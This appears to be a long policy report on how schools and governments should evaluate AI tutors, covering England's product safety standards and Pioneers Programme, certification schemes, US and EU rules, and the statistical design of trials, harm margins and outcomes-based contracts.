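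Accuracy, safety and sycophancy need retesting because they depend directly on the model's replies. Fortunately, these are also the cheapest claims to check. The paired-question test needs 600 short conversations for 200 questions, which software can run overnight. Effects on learning are expensive to measure, so it makes sense to repeat those trials only after a change that could plausibly alter how pupils learn. A reasonable set of triggers would be:

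| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The language model or its version | Accuracy, safety and sycophancy, before pupils use it |
| The rules on when the tutor gives answers | The same checks, then old and new versions compared on an unaided test |
| How pupils open the tutor or skip it | Take-up, and learning as well if take-up shifts by more than a quarter |
| The subject, age group or language | Everything, with pupils from the new group |
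| Nothing that the company has announced | A short set of the same questions every term |

The last row is there because a tutor's maker often rents its language model from another company, which may alter the model without much notice. If the tutor's answers to a fixed set of questions vary more than they normally do between runs, something has probably changed.

To compare the old and new versions, the company should keep the old one running in a random half of classes for a few weeks. Khan Academy gave everyone the new default at once in January 2026, so the default's effect on use is uncertain.

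These triggers work only if the buyer hears about the change. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* recommends that districts keep versioned "decision logs" for at least five years. For an AI tutor, the log should record the date of each change to the model, its instructions and the screen pupils see. If results fell in March, the district could then check whether the tutor had changed in February.

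## What public buyers now ask for

A school can insist on retesting after an update only if its contract or government rules give it that right. Most rules that public buyers now use mainly cover safety. Buyers often merge three questions: whether a tutor is safe and lawful, whether it does what the company says, and whether pupils learn more with it. A tutor can do well on the first two and still not raise exam scores, as happened with GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment.

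### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* contains the product safety standards that suppliers to English schools and colleges should meet. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation on 19 January 2026.

The new sections set unusually specific expectations for tutors. A tutor should begin with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should record how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, and report this to teachers. Pupils should not be able to bypass its time limits, but a teacher can override them by recording a reason. It should not flatter pupils or express unjustified confidence. Companies should have "robust and transparent evidence" for any claim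 about a product's impact.

A buyer can test some of these expectations in an afternoon, but the research behind them is uneven.

| Expectation | Can a buyer test it? | Research behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before full solutions | Yes, with scripted conversations | Fairly good, but with exceptions |
| Full solutions only after a genuine attempt | Partly, because someone must define "genuine" | Thin |
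| Reports on offloading | Yes, by checking the reports against known conversations | Thin on whether the counts predict learning |
| Time limits that pupils can't bypass | Yes | Thin, and the standards give no number of minutes |
| No flattery | Yes, with paired questions | Good on how often it happens, thin on how much it harms learning |
| Evidence for claims | Partly, because "robust" has no definition | Not applicable |

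The rule on solutions goes further than the evidence supports. It discourages complete worked examples as well as answers, unless a pupil has made an attempt or an exception applies, such as reviewing earlier material. But experiments since the 1980s, including John Sweller and Graham Cooper's work on algebra, have found that beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from trying to solve similar problems. In one of the trials in the Stanford review, college students who first got hints learned less than those who got answers immediately. Pupils new to a topic may most need to see a full solution.

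Time limits may protect some children, but they address overuse, which has been the less common problem in the trials so far. Few of the pupils working alone on the AI reading platform would have reached any sensible limit.

The standards also lack pass marks. Suppose a tester runs 200 conversations in which a pupil demands the answer without trying, and the tutor gives a full solution in six of them. Nobody can tell from the standards whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable. If the tutor should never do this, 200 conversations are too few to show that it meets the standard, because a tutor with no failures in 200 could still fail up to about 1.5% of the time.

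The standards also expect companies to test new versions for safety before release and to publish a "child-development impact plan" with their hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. These two expectations are less prominent, but they could be more useful to a buyer who cares about learning. Publishing the plan would bring some of the benefits of preregistration. However, the standards don't require a comparison group, so a company could follow its plan exactly and still not know whether its tutor had caused any change.

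### Who checks compliance

For now, companies mostly check their own compliance. The standards make the supplier responsible even for features that depend on another company's language model. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had worked with the department to develop the standards.

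Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* encourages schools to use the 13 standards as a buying checklist and gives examples of strong and weak supplier answers. The company also answers the checklist for Skye, its own spoken mathematics tutor. The checklist is useful, but a school should not let a supplier judge its own answers. For example, the standards discourage names that could make a product seem human, and an outside reviewer might question whether "Skye" complies.

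Reviewers will have to make many such judgements. *Call for Submissions*, from AIEOU, an AI and education group at the University of Oxford, invites people to submit imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or are hard to classify.

When the new sections came out, Davies suspected that many tools already in schools did not yet meet them. The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that certification and procurement rely heavily on companies' own documents, with little independent checking of how the software behaves. Finding out whether a tutor flatters pupils requires testing it, even if the company has promised in a policy document that it won't.

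Teachers often rely on each other instead. The Education Policy Institute's *What do we know about the teachers use of edtech* cites government survey data showing that 40% of teachers valued recommendations from other staff and 39% valued user reviews or the experience of schools that use technology well. Colleagues can say whether pupils log in and the software keeps crashing, but they can't know what the same pupils would have learned without it.

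### The Pioneers Programme

England is also paying companies to help write a standard specifically for AI tutors. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), offered up to eight identical research and development contracts. Under these contracts, companies improve products they already have and help design the standard, which the government will own and share with the rest of the market. The companies keep the rights to their prototypes, and the government does not buy tutors through the contracts.

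The tools are for pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged about 13 to 15, and cover English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages. They must meet the product safety standards. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* says successful tools will be available nationally from 2027 and could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

Each company had to apply with three or four state schools that together had at least 500 pupils in those two year groups. In at least three of the schools, the share of pupils eligible for free school meals, a common measure of disadvantage, had to be above the national average of 25.7%. This requirement is sensible given the programme's aim. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* describes 56 research reviews of classroom technology, almost none of which examined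 whether results differed by pupils' social background.

But the partner schools also needed satisfactory inspection results, including for leadership, and could have no unresolved safeguarding problems with the department. These precautions are reasonable for a first trial, though they mean that a tutor may work better in the partner schools than in badly run ones. From September 2026, the government may add schools with more deprivation or less experience of technology, which would help show how widely the results apply.

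In the notice, officials described the tutors on the market as "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base". Yet the published entry conditions required companies to show expertise, scale and a product already used with secondary pupils, and did not require evidence that pupils had learned more with it.

Kenney, in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, lists the eight winners as Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. They share £2.88 million equally, or £360,000 each. The government had announced £300,000 each, and the difference is exactly the 20% rate of value added tax. (Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) counts only UK companies.)

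Three of the eight already have trial evidence of their own. Google and Eedi have their supervised UK trial, and Medly has its four-week evaluation. Neither shows how an AI tutor affects disadvantaged pupils over a whole year.

The government's case for its AI tutoring programme relies on research about human tutors. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, reports that the department cited an average gain of five months' progress from one-to-one tuition. That figure comes from the Education Endowment Foundation's review of studies in which an adult taught the pupil. Becky Francis, the Foundation's chief executive, said that "the evidence on AI provision is in its infancy".

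### Can the trials finish before the rollout?

The government has promised to test the tools before making them widely available. *AI Classroom Tutors*, a page from its Incubator for AI, promises "rigorous, real-world trials". Some are planned through the Department for Education's EdTech Testbed, a programme for trying products in schools and colleges. The government has set aside up to £23 million for testing AI and other educational technology.

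*Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* sets out possible designs for the testbed and the trade-offs between outcomes. In its application form, *Expression of Interest*, the Department for Education asked companies to summarise any existing evidence of impact, including earlier evaluations. Officials can at least compare this evidence with the new results.

Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the government would evaluate the tutors carefully, adding, "If it does not work, we will not do it". The timetable makes that promise hard to keep. A trial lasting the whole 2026–27 school year would end in July 2027, leaving only a few months to mark tests, analyse the results and decide before the national launch due by the end of that year. There would be no time to see whether gains lasted. Shorter trials would fit, but they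 would provide little evidence on dependence or on whether pupils keep using the tutor once it is no longer new.

The testbed also needs many more pupils for each product than the minimum in the partner schools, or most results may be inconclusive. A trial of one company's tutor on 500 pupils, with half chosen at random to use it, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.25 SD, or 0.18 SD if earlier scores explained half the variation in later ones. It would probably miss an effect as small as the one in Tennessee.

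The tests also don't match the planned use. The government's announcement described testing in schools under teacher supervision, but Acland-Hood said the tools were for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". If pupils will use the tools for homework, the trials need to include it.

In a related objection, Carl Morris, vice-president of the Tutors' Association, told Kenney that an educator might not be involved when a child uses the tools. Its president, John Nichols, added that one classroom teacher could not look closely at every conversation. The association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, wants smaller trials before a national launch. Its members compete with AI tutors for work, but the point about supervision is sound, because the best evidence for Google and Eedi's tutor comes from conversations that a person checked message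 by message.

The Incubator for AI is separately developing national benchmarks, for which teachers write example classroom interactions and scoring criteria. The benchmarks are meant to ensure that the underlying models meet a minimum standard before schools try them. The Incubator says the benchmarks are not, at this stage, intended to help schools judge whether a tool is suitable. That limit is sensible because little research connects benchmark scores with learning.

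### What happened when reviewers asked for evidence

Unlike the testbed, which creates new evidence, the EdTech Evidence Board tried to judge evidence that companies already had. The Chartered College of Teaching, the professional body for teachers, ran the pilot with government money and describes it in *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, a small number of companies submitted portfolios of evidence, and trained reviewers judged them against common criteria. Seven board members were then to ratify the reviewers' decisions, according to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*.

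*Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that many companies made claims about their products, but most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate". The evidence also often did not match what schools needed.

The pilot covered educational technology in general, so its findings may not hold for AI tutors. A claim that nobody can substantiate may also be true. But companies that let reviewers examine their evidence are probably more confident in it than most, so other companies' evidence may well be worse. At the very least, schools can't assume that a company has good evidence just because it makes a precise claim.

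### Certification by the government

Seven weeks later, on 10 November 2026, the department set out plans for a certification scheme. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) reports that the department would run it in-house and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) says the proposals cover AI tutors and other products, such as platforms for pupils with special educational needs. Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

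5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that ministers rejected an earlier attempt to put clear standards into law and agreed only to "consider consulting" on certification. By November, an education minister was warning of a "Wild West" in educational technology, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026).

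Certification would give schools better assurance than a supplier's own declaration. But it will focus on safety requirements, so it would not by itself fix the problem the evidence pilot found. Schools could easily take a government certificate as a sign that a tutor works. The department could reduce that risk by stating on every certificate whether anyone has tested the product's effect on learning, and by checking companies' claims under the existing clause on robust evidence.

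Running the scheme in-house also creates a conflict of interest, because the department is promoting AI tutoring and working with the eight Pioneers on their tools, and may soon have to decide whether to certify those companies' products. Outside testers could do the checks, and the department could decide only what happens to products that fail.

### Evidence rules and certificates in the United States

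American federal law comes closer to requiring evidence that a product improves learning, but only when districts spend certain federal funds. Districts that use the funds reserved for improving struggling schools must choose approaches that meet one of the top three ESSA evidence tiers. A district that buys an AI tutor with its ordinary budget usually doesn't have to meet this requirement. In July 2025, the US Department of Education told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI, including tutoring, if they followed the existing rules for each grant.

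State rules mostly protect pupils' data. In New York, a company that receives pupils' personal data must have a contract that includes a privacy and security plan, and it may not sell the data. Illinois requires written agreements with companies and makes districts publish lists of them. District purchasing rules add competitive bidding, which helps a district get a fair price but can't make up for missing evidence about whether an AI tutor helps or harms learners.

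Some school districts have tied part of a supplier's payment to results, as Ector County in Texas did for online tutoring by people. These contracts give companies a reason to care whether pupils attend and learn. But if a district measures progress without a comparison group, it can end up paying a bonus for progress that pupils would have made in ordinary lessons.

Companies can also apply for voluntary certificates, which vary greatly in what they verify:

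| Certificate or rating | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Promise's Research-Based Design | Whether the company based its design on research about learning | Whether pupils learn more |
| Digital Promise's ESSA Tier 3 certification | Whether a correlational study found a benefit | Whether the product caused it |
| Digital Promise's Responsibly Designed AI | How the company handles bias, privacy and human control | Whether pupils learn more |
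| 1EdTech's data privacy certification | The company's privacy policies and terms | How well the tutor teaches |
| Common Sense Media's privacy ratings | The company's published policies | Whether its practice matches them |

These certificates cover design and privacy, so even four of them are not evidence that students learn from a product, though the company may have put real work into it.

### The failure of "Ed" in Los Angeles

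In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to give pupils and parents personal guidance on schoolwork, grades and attendance. The district had agreed to pay the start-up AllHere up to $6 million. Three months after the launch, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave and its chief executive left. The district switched the chatbot off after spending about $3 million.

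A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the system had shared pupils' personal information unnecessarily and processed some of it overseas, against the district's rules. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the founder had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the company had earned about $11,000.

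Ed was more of an assistant than a tutor, and it closed too soon for anyone to measure its effect on learning. Its failure still matters to buyers of tutors, because a product can pass a demonstration and meet written privacy rules while the company behind it is running out of money. A district should check a supplier's accounts and confirm its claimed customers before signing. It should also pay in stages and keep a copy of its own data, so it can switch products if the company fails.

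### Tutors under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates an AI tutor by its intended use. It lists as high-risk any system intended to decide admissions, assess the level of education a person should receive, detect cheating in tests, or evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results only steer what the pupil studies next. The list probably covers a tutor that estimates each pupil's skill and chooses the next problem, like the one in Taipei, but probably not a chatbot that explains fractions on request. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and state how accurate the system is. For education, they generally assess their own compliance, and they do not have to prove that pupils learn more. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December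 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to education, and the later one to AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys. The Act already bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company that builds a voice tutor for England that detects distress would need legal advice before selling it in the EU.

### Which rules answer which question

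| Rules or programme | Safe and lawful? | Does what the company says? | Improves learning? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Yes | Partly | Only if the company claims it does | Suppliers, with schools free to ask |
| England's national benchmarks | Partly | Partly | No | Government |
| Testbed trials | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the trials are large and long enough | Government, with suppliers also reporting |
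| EdTech Evidence Board pilot | No | Partly | Yes, from existing evidence | Trained reviewers |
| England's planned certification | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Department for Education |
| US evidence tiers | No | No | Yes, for some federal money | States and districts |
| US state privacy laws | Yes, for data | No | No | Districts and state officials |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly suppliers |

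Most of these rules are strongest on the first question, understandably, because a school must not use a tutor that leaks pupils' data, however well it teaches, and safety checks are quicker than trials. Tollon and Wieczorek, in *Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)*, argue that AI still has to meet a much lower standard than other changes in education. They say that schools usually pilot and evaluate changes to teaching or staffing, whereas AI tutors are spreading because of commercial claims and enthusiasm. They give ordinary school policy too much credit, since much of it is also untested, but their description fits many of the AI tutors that have reached pupils.

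Suppliers tend to argue that a well-designed tutor should be judged separately from an open chatbot. Third Space Learning's *One-To-One Tutoring Works* cites the Turkish experiment in accepting that open AI tools without educational design are unsafe for pupils, and doubts that "anyone serious disputes this". The distinction is useful, but the evidence against open tools is less settled than the company suggests, since students at Middlebury College learned more with ordinary ChatGPT. The failings of open chatbots also do not show that a particular guarded tutor works.

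### Should there be a national standard at all?

Ben Williamson objects to the standard itself as well as to England's move from prototypes to a national launch. In the paper that Downes (2026) summarises, he argues that proposing a standard leaves no place for the idea that AI might be "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". According to Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, the paper also argues that the process locks in a model shaped by industry, with schools serving as "living laboratories".

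Industry has been closely involved in the process. The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK conference* (January 2026) named Microsoft, Pearson and a suppliers' trade association as partners in meeting the safety standards. Pearson later won one of the eight contracts to help design the tutoring standard. Consulting companies is reasonable because they know things about their products that officials don't, but a company that helps write a standard has an obvious interest in one that its own product can meet.

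The public has had some say. Davies notes that many of the January changes reflect what students said in a consultation on AI in education, and the certification scheme is also open for comment. EdCentral's *Social media ban for under 16s is no panacea, say heads* reports that school leaders have used a government consultation to warn of "overreliance" on educational technology and AI. These discussions can change how the tutors work, but they are a weaker way to ask whether a government should offer AI tutoring to poorer children when richer families can pay for a human tutor.

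Cat Scutt of the Chartered College of Teaching is more hopeful. She told Chantler-Hicks that AI tutoring could make a difference to disadvantaged pupils if "done well", and that designing it with teachers would make success much more likely. Susannah Hardyman, who runs the education charity Impetus, sees potential in using AI tutoring alongside human tutors and teachers, and wants a robust evaluation. Disadvantaged pupils need the help, since only 25.6% of them achieved a strong pass in English and mathematics in 2024–25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils.

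Williamson is right that a trial can't decide whether AI tutoring is the kind of help those pupils should get. But setting a standard doesn't have to end that debate if the government can still decide against a national launch. Acland-Hood's promise to stop if the tutors don't work would be more credible if the department published, before the results arrive, how small a gain or how large a harm would make it stop.

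## Designing an evaluation that could justify a purchase

An education authority can only keep a promise to drop an ineffective tutor if its trial can show whether the tutor works. Suppose an authority with 40 secondary schools is considering an AI mathematics tutor that costs £20 per pupil per year. It plans to give the tutor to 20 schools chosen by lottery and to test 60 pupils in each of the 40 schools at the end of the year.

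### What 40 schools can detect

Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 60 pupils from one school provide less information about a tutor than 60 pupils from 60 schools. Bloom, Richburg-Hayes and Black (2005), in *Using Covariates to Improve Precision*, give a formula for the minimum detectable effect when a lottery assigns whole schools. With two equal groups it becomes:

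minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 × (S + P ÷ pupils per school) ÷ number of schools)

S is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools and isn't explained by earlier scores. P is the corresponding share for variation between pupils within a school. Multiplying by 2.8 gives the true effect size at which the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

In this authority, 15% of the variation is between schools and 85% is within them. Earlier scores explain 70% of the variation between schools and 50% of the variation within them.

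S = 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

P = 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 × (0.045 + 0.425 ÷ 60) ÷ 40) = 0.20 SD

The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 SD on either side of the result. To detect an effect of 0.06 SD, about the size of the Tennessee gain, the authority would need roughly 450 schools.

Testing more pupils in the same schools barely helps. Testing 120 pupils per school instead of 60 lowers the minimum detectable effect by less than 0.01 SD, whereas including 80 schools would lower it to 0.14 SD. Using earlier scores helps far more, because without them the minimum detectable effect would be 0.36 SD. Bloom and colleagues found that using earlier scores reduces the number of schools a trial needs to about half in American primary schools, a fifth in middle schools and a tenth in high schools, though the figures for older pupils come from only two districts.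 If earlier scores explained 90% of the differences between this authority's schools, its trial could detect an effect of 0.13 SD.

The authority also has to decide the smallest gain worth paying for. Dong and Maynard (2013), in *PowerUp!*, call this the minimum relevant effect size and advise planning a trial that can detect it. If such a trial finds nothing, any effect it missed was probably too small to matter. At £20 a pupil, the authority decides that a gain of 0.06 SD would be enough. Cheap software is harder to test because a smaller gain justifies buying it, and detecting a smaller gain takes a larger trial.

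### Using year groups and neighbouring authorities

The authority could detect a much smaller effect by running the lottery within schools. Suppose the 60 pupils in each school are one class of 30 from Year 7 and another from Year 8, and the lottery decides which year group gets the tutor. Every school then has its own comparison group, so differences between schools largely cancel out. If unexplained differences between year groups in the same school make up 2% of the variation, the trial can detect an effect of 0.12 SD with the same 2,400 pupils. Three similar authorities could also join, bringing the number of schools to 160.

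| Design | Minimum detectable effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 schools, lottery between schools | 0.20 SD | ±0.14 SD |
| 40 schools, lottery between year groups | 0.12 SD | ±0.08 SD |
| 160 schools, lottery between schools | 0.10 SD | ±0.07 SD |
| 160 schools, lottery between year groups | 0.06 SD | ±0.04 SD |

Only the last design can reliably detect the gain the authority cares about.

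In a lottery within schools, teachers may use what they learn from the tutor with the other year group, which would make the tutor's effect look smaller. Bloom and colleagues think this spillover may be negligible for computerised teaching, but note that researchers know little about when it matters. With an AI tutor, the company can at least restrict logins to the pupils assigned to use it.

The Tennessee trial used this kind of lottery, and its analysis plan, Oreopoulos and Low's *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (2026), describes two problems that arose. At one school, a teacher who thought the software was efficient enrolled extra pupils in the year group that had it. The two groups were no longer comparable, so the researchers excluded the school. The lottery had also assigned year groups rather than individual pupils, so some pupils gained or lost the programme when they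 moved up a year. The invented authority should fix the list of pupils before the lottery and keep each pupil's assignment until the final test.

### Why "no significant harm" is not evidence of safety

Suppose the authority runs its original trial with whole schools, and pupils with the tutor score 0.05 SD lower than the others. The interval runs from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.09. These data are compatible with a loss almost as large as the one GPT Base caused in Turkey, yet a company could truthfully report "no significant harm". If the tutor lowered scores by 0.10 SD, a trial of this size would find no significant harm about seven times out of ten.

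Smaller trials are more likely to produce this reassuring result. To prevent that, the authority should set a harm margin, the largest loss it would accept, before anyone sees the scores. The tutor then passes only if the 95% confidence interval for its effect rules out a loss as large as the margin. Medical researchers use the same test, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one.

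The authority chooses a margin of 0.05 SD. This is not a trivial loss, since it equals about two months of progress for pupils who normally gain 0.3 SD a year. But even this margin is demanding for a small trial:

| Design | Result needed to pass | Chance that a tutor with no effect passes | Chance that a tutor adding 0.06 SD passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 schools, lottery between schools | +0.09 SD | 10% | 33% |
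| 40 schools, lottery between year groups | +0.03 SD | 23% | 76% |
| 160 schools, lottery between schools | +0.02 SD | 28% | 86% |
| 160 schools, lottery between year groups | −0.01 SD | 68% | Over 99% |

In every design, a tutor that really lowers scores by 0.05 SD has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The smallest trial keeps that chance low by failing most harmless tutors too. Failing therefore means that nobody has yet ruled out a loss the authority considers unacceptable, not that the tutor is harmful.

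### Who should have to prove what

A harm test puts the burden of proof on the tutor. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026), by a task force at the American research institute Brookings, makes the best-known case for this. The task force consulted more than 500 people in 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies, and concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits. It argues that the risks differ in kind from the benefits, because damage to children's basic capacity to learn could keep them from benefiting at all.

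The task force notes that research on children and social media arrived after companies had built their businesses around keeping users engaged. It suggests that governments consider testing general-purpose chatbots and AI companions the way they test medicines, with a series of trials, public labels for proven harms and continued monitoring. It also recommends small pilots before any expansion.

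The conclusion about risks is less secure than these recommendations. In the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), William Penuel found that the Brookings report does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. According to Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that there is little rigorous long-term evidence on how AI affects learning. A list of serious possible harms is a good reason to test for them, but it can't establish that they outweigh the benefits. The comparison with medicines also concerns chatbots and companions, and the task force favours tools that "teach, not tell".

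Waiting can also harm pupils. If the tutor works, every pupil without it misses a year's gain, and many of them will be using answer-giving chatbots at home in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how likely the tutor is to work. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 70% chance that the tutor adds 0.06 SD a year and a 30% chance that it subtracts the same amount. Suppose also that the decision covers five years, the yearly effects add up, and half the pupils have the tutor during a one-year trial.

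| Policy | Expected gain per pupil over five years |
|---|---|
| Buy for everyone now | 0.12 SD |
| Smallest trial, then buy only if the gain is statistically significant | 0.03 SD |
| Smallest trial, then buy if the result is above zero | 0.13 SD |
| Largest trial, then buy only if the gain is statistically significant | 0.15 SD |
| Largest trial, then buy if the result is above zero | 0.18 SD |

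The worst policy here is to demand strict proof from a trial too small to provide it, because the authority would usually reject a good tutor. Critics who say caution deprives pupils of help are right about that policy. But a large trial is better than buying immediately, even if the authority demands strict proof.

The answer changes if the possible harm is bigger than the possible gain. If the bad outcome were a loss of 0.20 SD a year, buying now would lower each pupil's expected score by 0.09 SD over the five years, while the largest trial with the strict rule would still raise it by 0.13 SD. Buyers should therefore require stronger evidence for an open chatbot that gives full answers than for a guarded tutor with sound earlier results. This calculation covers only test scores, and dependence that lasted beyond the five years would be a further reason for caution.

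### The rest of the plan

The authority recruits the other three and chooses the largest design. Its plan also needs to settle the following points:

| Part of the plan | What the authority does | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The other year group uses ordinary practice software for the same hour each week | Extra practice time could look like an effect of the AI |
| First test | Pupils take an independently written test in June, without devices | Help from the tutor could pass for learning |
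| Delayed test | They take another in November, after four months without the tutor | A gain could fade, or a lasting loss could go unnoticed |
| Use | The company hands over logs for every pupil offered the tutor | It could report only its keenest users |
| Versions | The company dates every change to the model, instructions and screen | Nobody would know which product the result describes |
| Analysis | An outside team runs the lottery and analyses the scores | The seller could choose the most flattering method |
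| Publication | The team publishes its plan before the lottery and its results by a fixed date | A disappointing trial could disappear |

The timing of the published plan matters. Oreopoulos and Low dated theirs 13 May 2026, when four of the trial's five terms were over. They state that they chose which schools to exclude before analysing the outcomes, and there is no reason to doubt this, but readers cannot verify it. Their plan does set a good example by naming one main test and one main measure of use, minutes of practice, and by labelling most other analyses as secondary or exploratory.

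The authorities also agree what each result in November would lead them to do. With a margin of error of 0.04 SD, the possibilities look like this:

| Example result | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +0.07 SD | 0.03 to 0.11 | Buy |
| +0.03 SD | −0.01 to 0.07 | Test for another year, because a worthwhile gain is still possible |
| +0.01 SD | −0.03 to 0.05 | Don't buy, because the gain is too small to be worthwhile |
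| −0.02 SD | −0.06 to 0.02 | Don't buy, because the tutor has failed the harm test |

### Results for particular groups of pupils

An average gain can hide a loss for some pupils, so the plan should name a few groups to examine separately. The authorities choose disadvantaged pupils and those with low earlier scores. If they examined ten unrelated groups instead, a tutor with no effect would produce at least one statistically significant result about 40% of the time.

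Results for small groups are less precise. If a quarter of pupils are disadvantaged, the margin of error for their effect is about 0.06 SD instead of 0.04. If they gain 0.04 SD and other pupils gain 0.07, only the second gain is statistically significant, and a newspaper might report that the tutor doesn't help disadvantaged pupils. But the difference between the two gains is 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so the tutor may have helped both groups equally.

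The trial can also miss a loss in a small group. Oreopoulos and Low warn in their plan that a null result for a subgroup is not evidence of no effect. The harm test therefore also applies separately to disadvantaged pupils. If the tutor passes overall but fails for these pupils, the authorities should extend the trial for them before buying them the tutor.

### Keeping a record of harm

Some harms won't show up in test scores. A tutor might miss a message about self-harm, expose a pupil's data or teach a whole class a wrong method. Medical trials record adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. The authorities can keep a similar record by giving teachers and pupils a short form and grading each report for seriousness. They can also name someone who can switch off the tutor the same day.

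Evaluators should record signs of harm in the comparison group as well. If 12 pupils with the tutor and 11 without it report distress about mathematics, the tutor probably isn't the cause. Evaluators should also read a random sample of conversations, because pupils can't report a tutor's mistake they haven't noticed.

Even if none of the 4,800 pupils who have the tutor in the trial comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, about 15 of the 24,000 pupils for whom the first authority might eventually buy the tutor would be seriously harmed each year. This is a strong argument for the continued monitoring that Brookings recommends.

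### Paying for results

The tutoring deal in Ector County, Texas, was an outcomes-based contract, which ties part of the price to pupils' results. It was part of a five-district pilot described in the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Five Districts Are Experimenting With Holding Vendors to Strict Standards on Tutoring*. In the pilot, up to 40% of the contract value depended on results, sometimes after as little as 12 weeks. K-12 Dive reports that the number of completed contracts grew from five to 46 between 2022 and 2025. Michigan now requires schools to use such contracts if they want a share of a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

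The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting (2026), a non-profit that promotes the approach, says that companies achieved 56% of the outcomes in the 46 contracts. This figure doesn't show how many pupils would have reached the same targets anyway.

In the first independent evaluation, commissioned by the Center, Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation WestEd studied eight districts. According to KQED's *How Can Schools Ensure Their Vendors Deliver Results For Students?*, they compared pupils who scored just below the cut-off for extra help with similar pupils just above it. Only four of the ten programmes kept to their cut-offs well enough for this comparison. In the others, schools filled empty places with stronger pupils or failed to get eligible ones to attend. Three of the four raised achievement. The fourth was an online tutoring programme that ran for about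 two months instead of the planned 25 weeks.

When a school insists on helping its weakest pupils first, giving the tutor to those below a cut-off score is a reasonable substitute for a lottery. But Dong and Maynard cite an estimate that such a study needs about 2.75 times as many pupils as one using a lottery, even under favourable assumptions.

*Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of the successful programmes, an AI reading tutor, raised the share of second-graders who reached proficiency by 28 percentage points but did not bring similar gains for older pupils. The Center's director told The Hechinger Report that this shows "what's working for whom". It may, but chance can also produce a large gain in only one year group, so a district should repeat the test before buying the tutor for second-graders alone.

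The evaluation can't show that the contracts helped, because each district also received about $80,000 worth of coaching, which could have improved attendance without any financial incentive. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Research and Insights* therefore goes too far when it says the evaluation found that the contracts improved student outcomes. The contracts didn't save money, and some companies lost money on them. One company complained to the researchers of bearing "an outsized share of the risk", since a school's failures could reduce the company's payment.

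The more reliable benefit of these contracts is that districts and companies monitor participation closely. They met regularly to check who was attending, and Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026) describes much higher use of educational software under these contracts. Many pupils ignore AI tutors, so this monitoring could be worth more than the discount for a poor result.

### A contract for the invented authority

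The authority signs in stages, so that it never commits more money than the evidence supports.

**Checks and pilot.** Before any pupil logs in, the company signs the data agreement and the tutor passes tests of accuracy, safety and false agreement. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026) also advises putting privacy and safety terms in place first. Four schools then use the tutor for half a term. If fewer than half the pupils use it for 30 minutes a week, the authority fixes the problem or stops. The pilot is too small to measure learning. Santa Ana's school district in California began with 42 pupils, and even a perfect lottery among that many could detect only effects of about 0.6 SD or larger.

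**Trial.** The authority pays the normal price for the pupils who have the tutor, whatever the result. The company gets no veto over publication.

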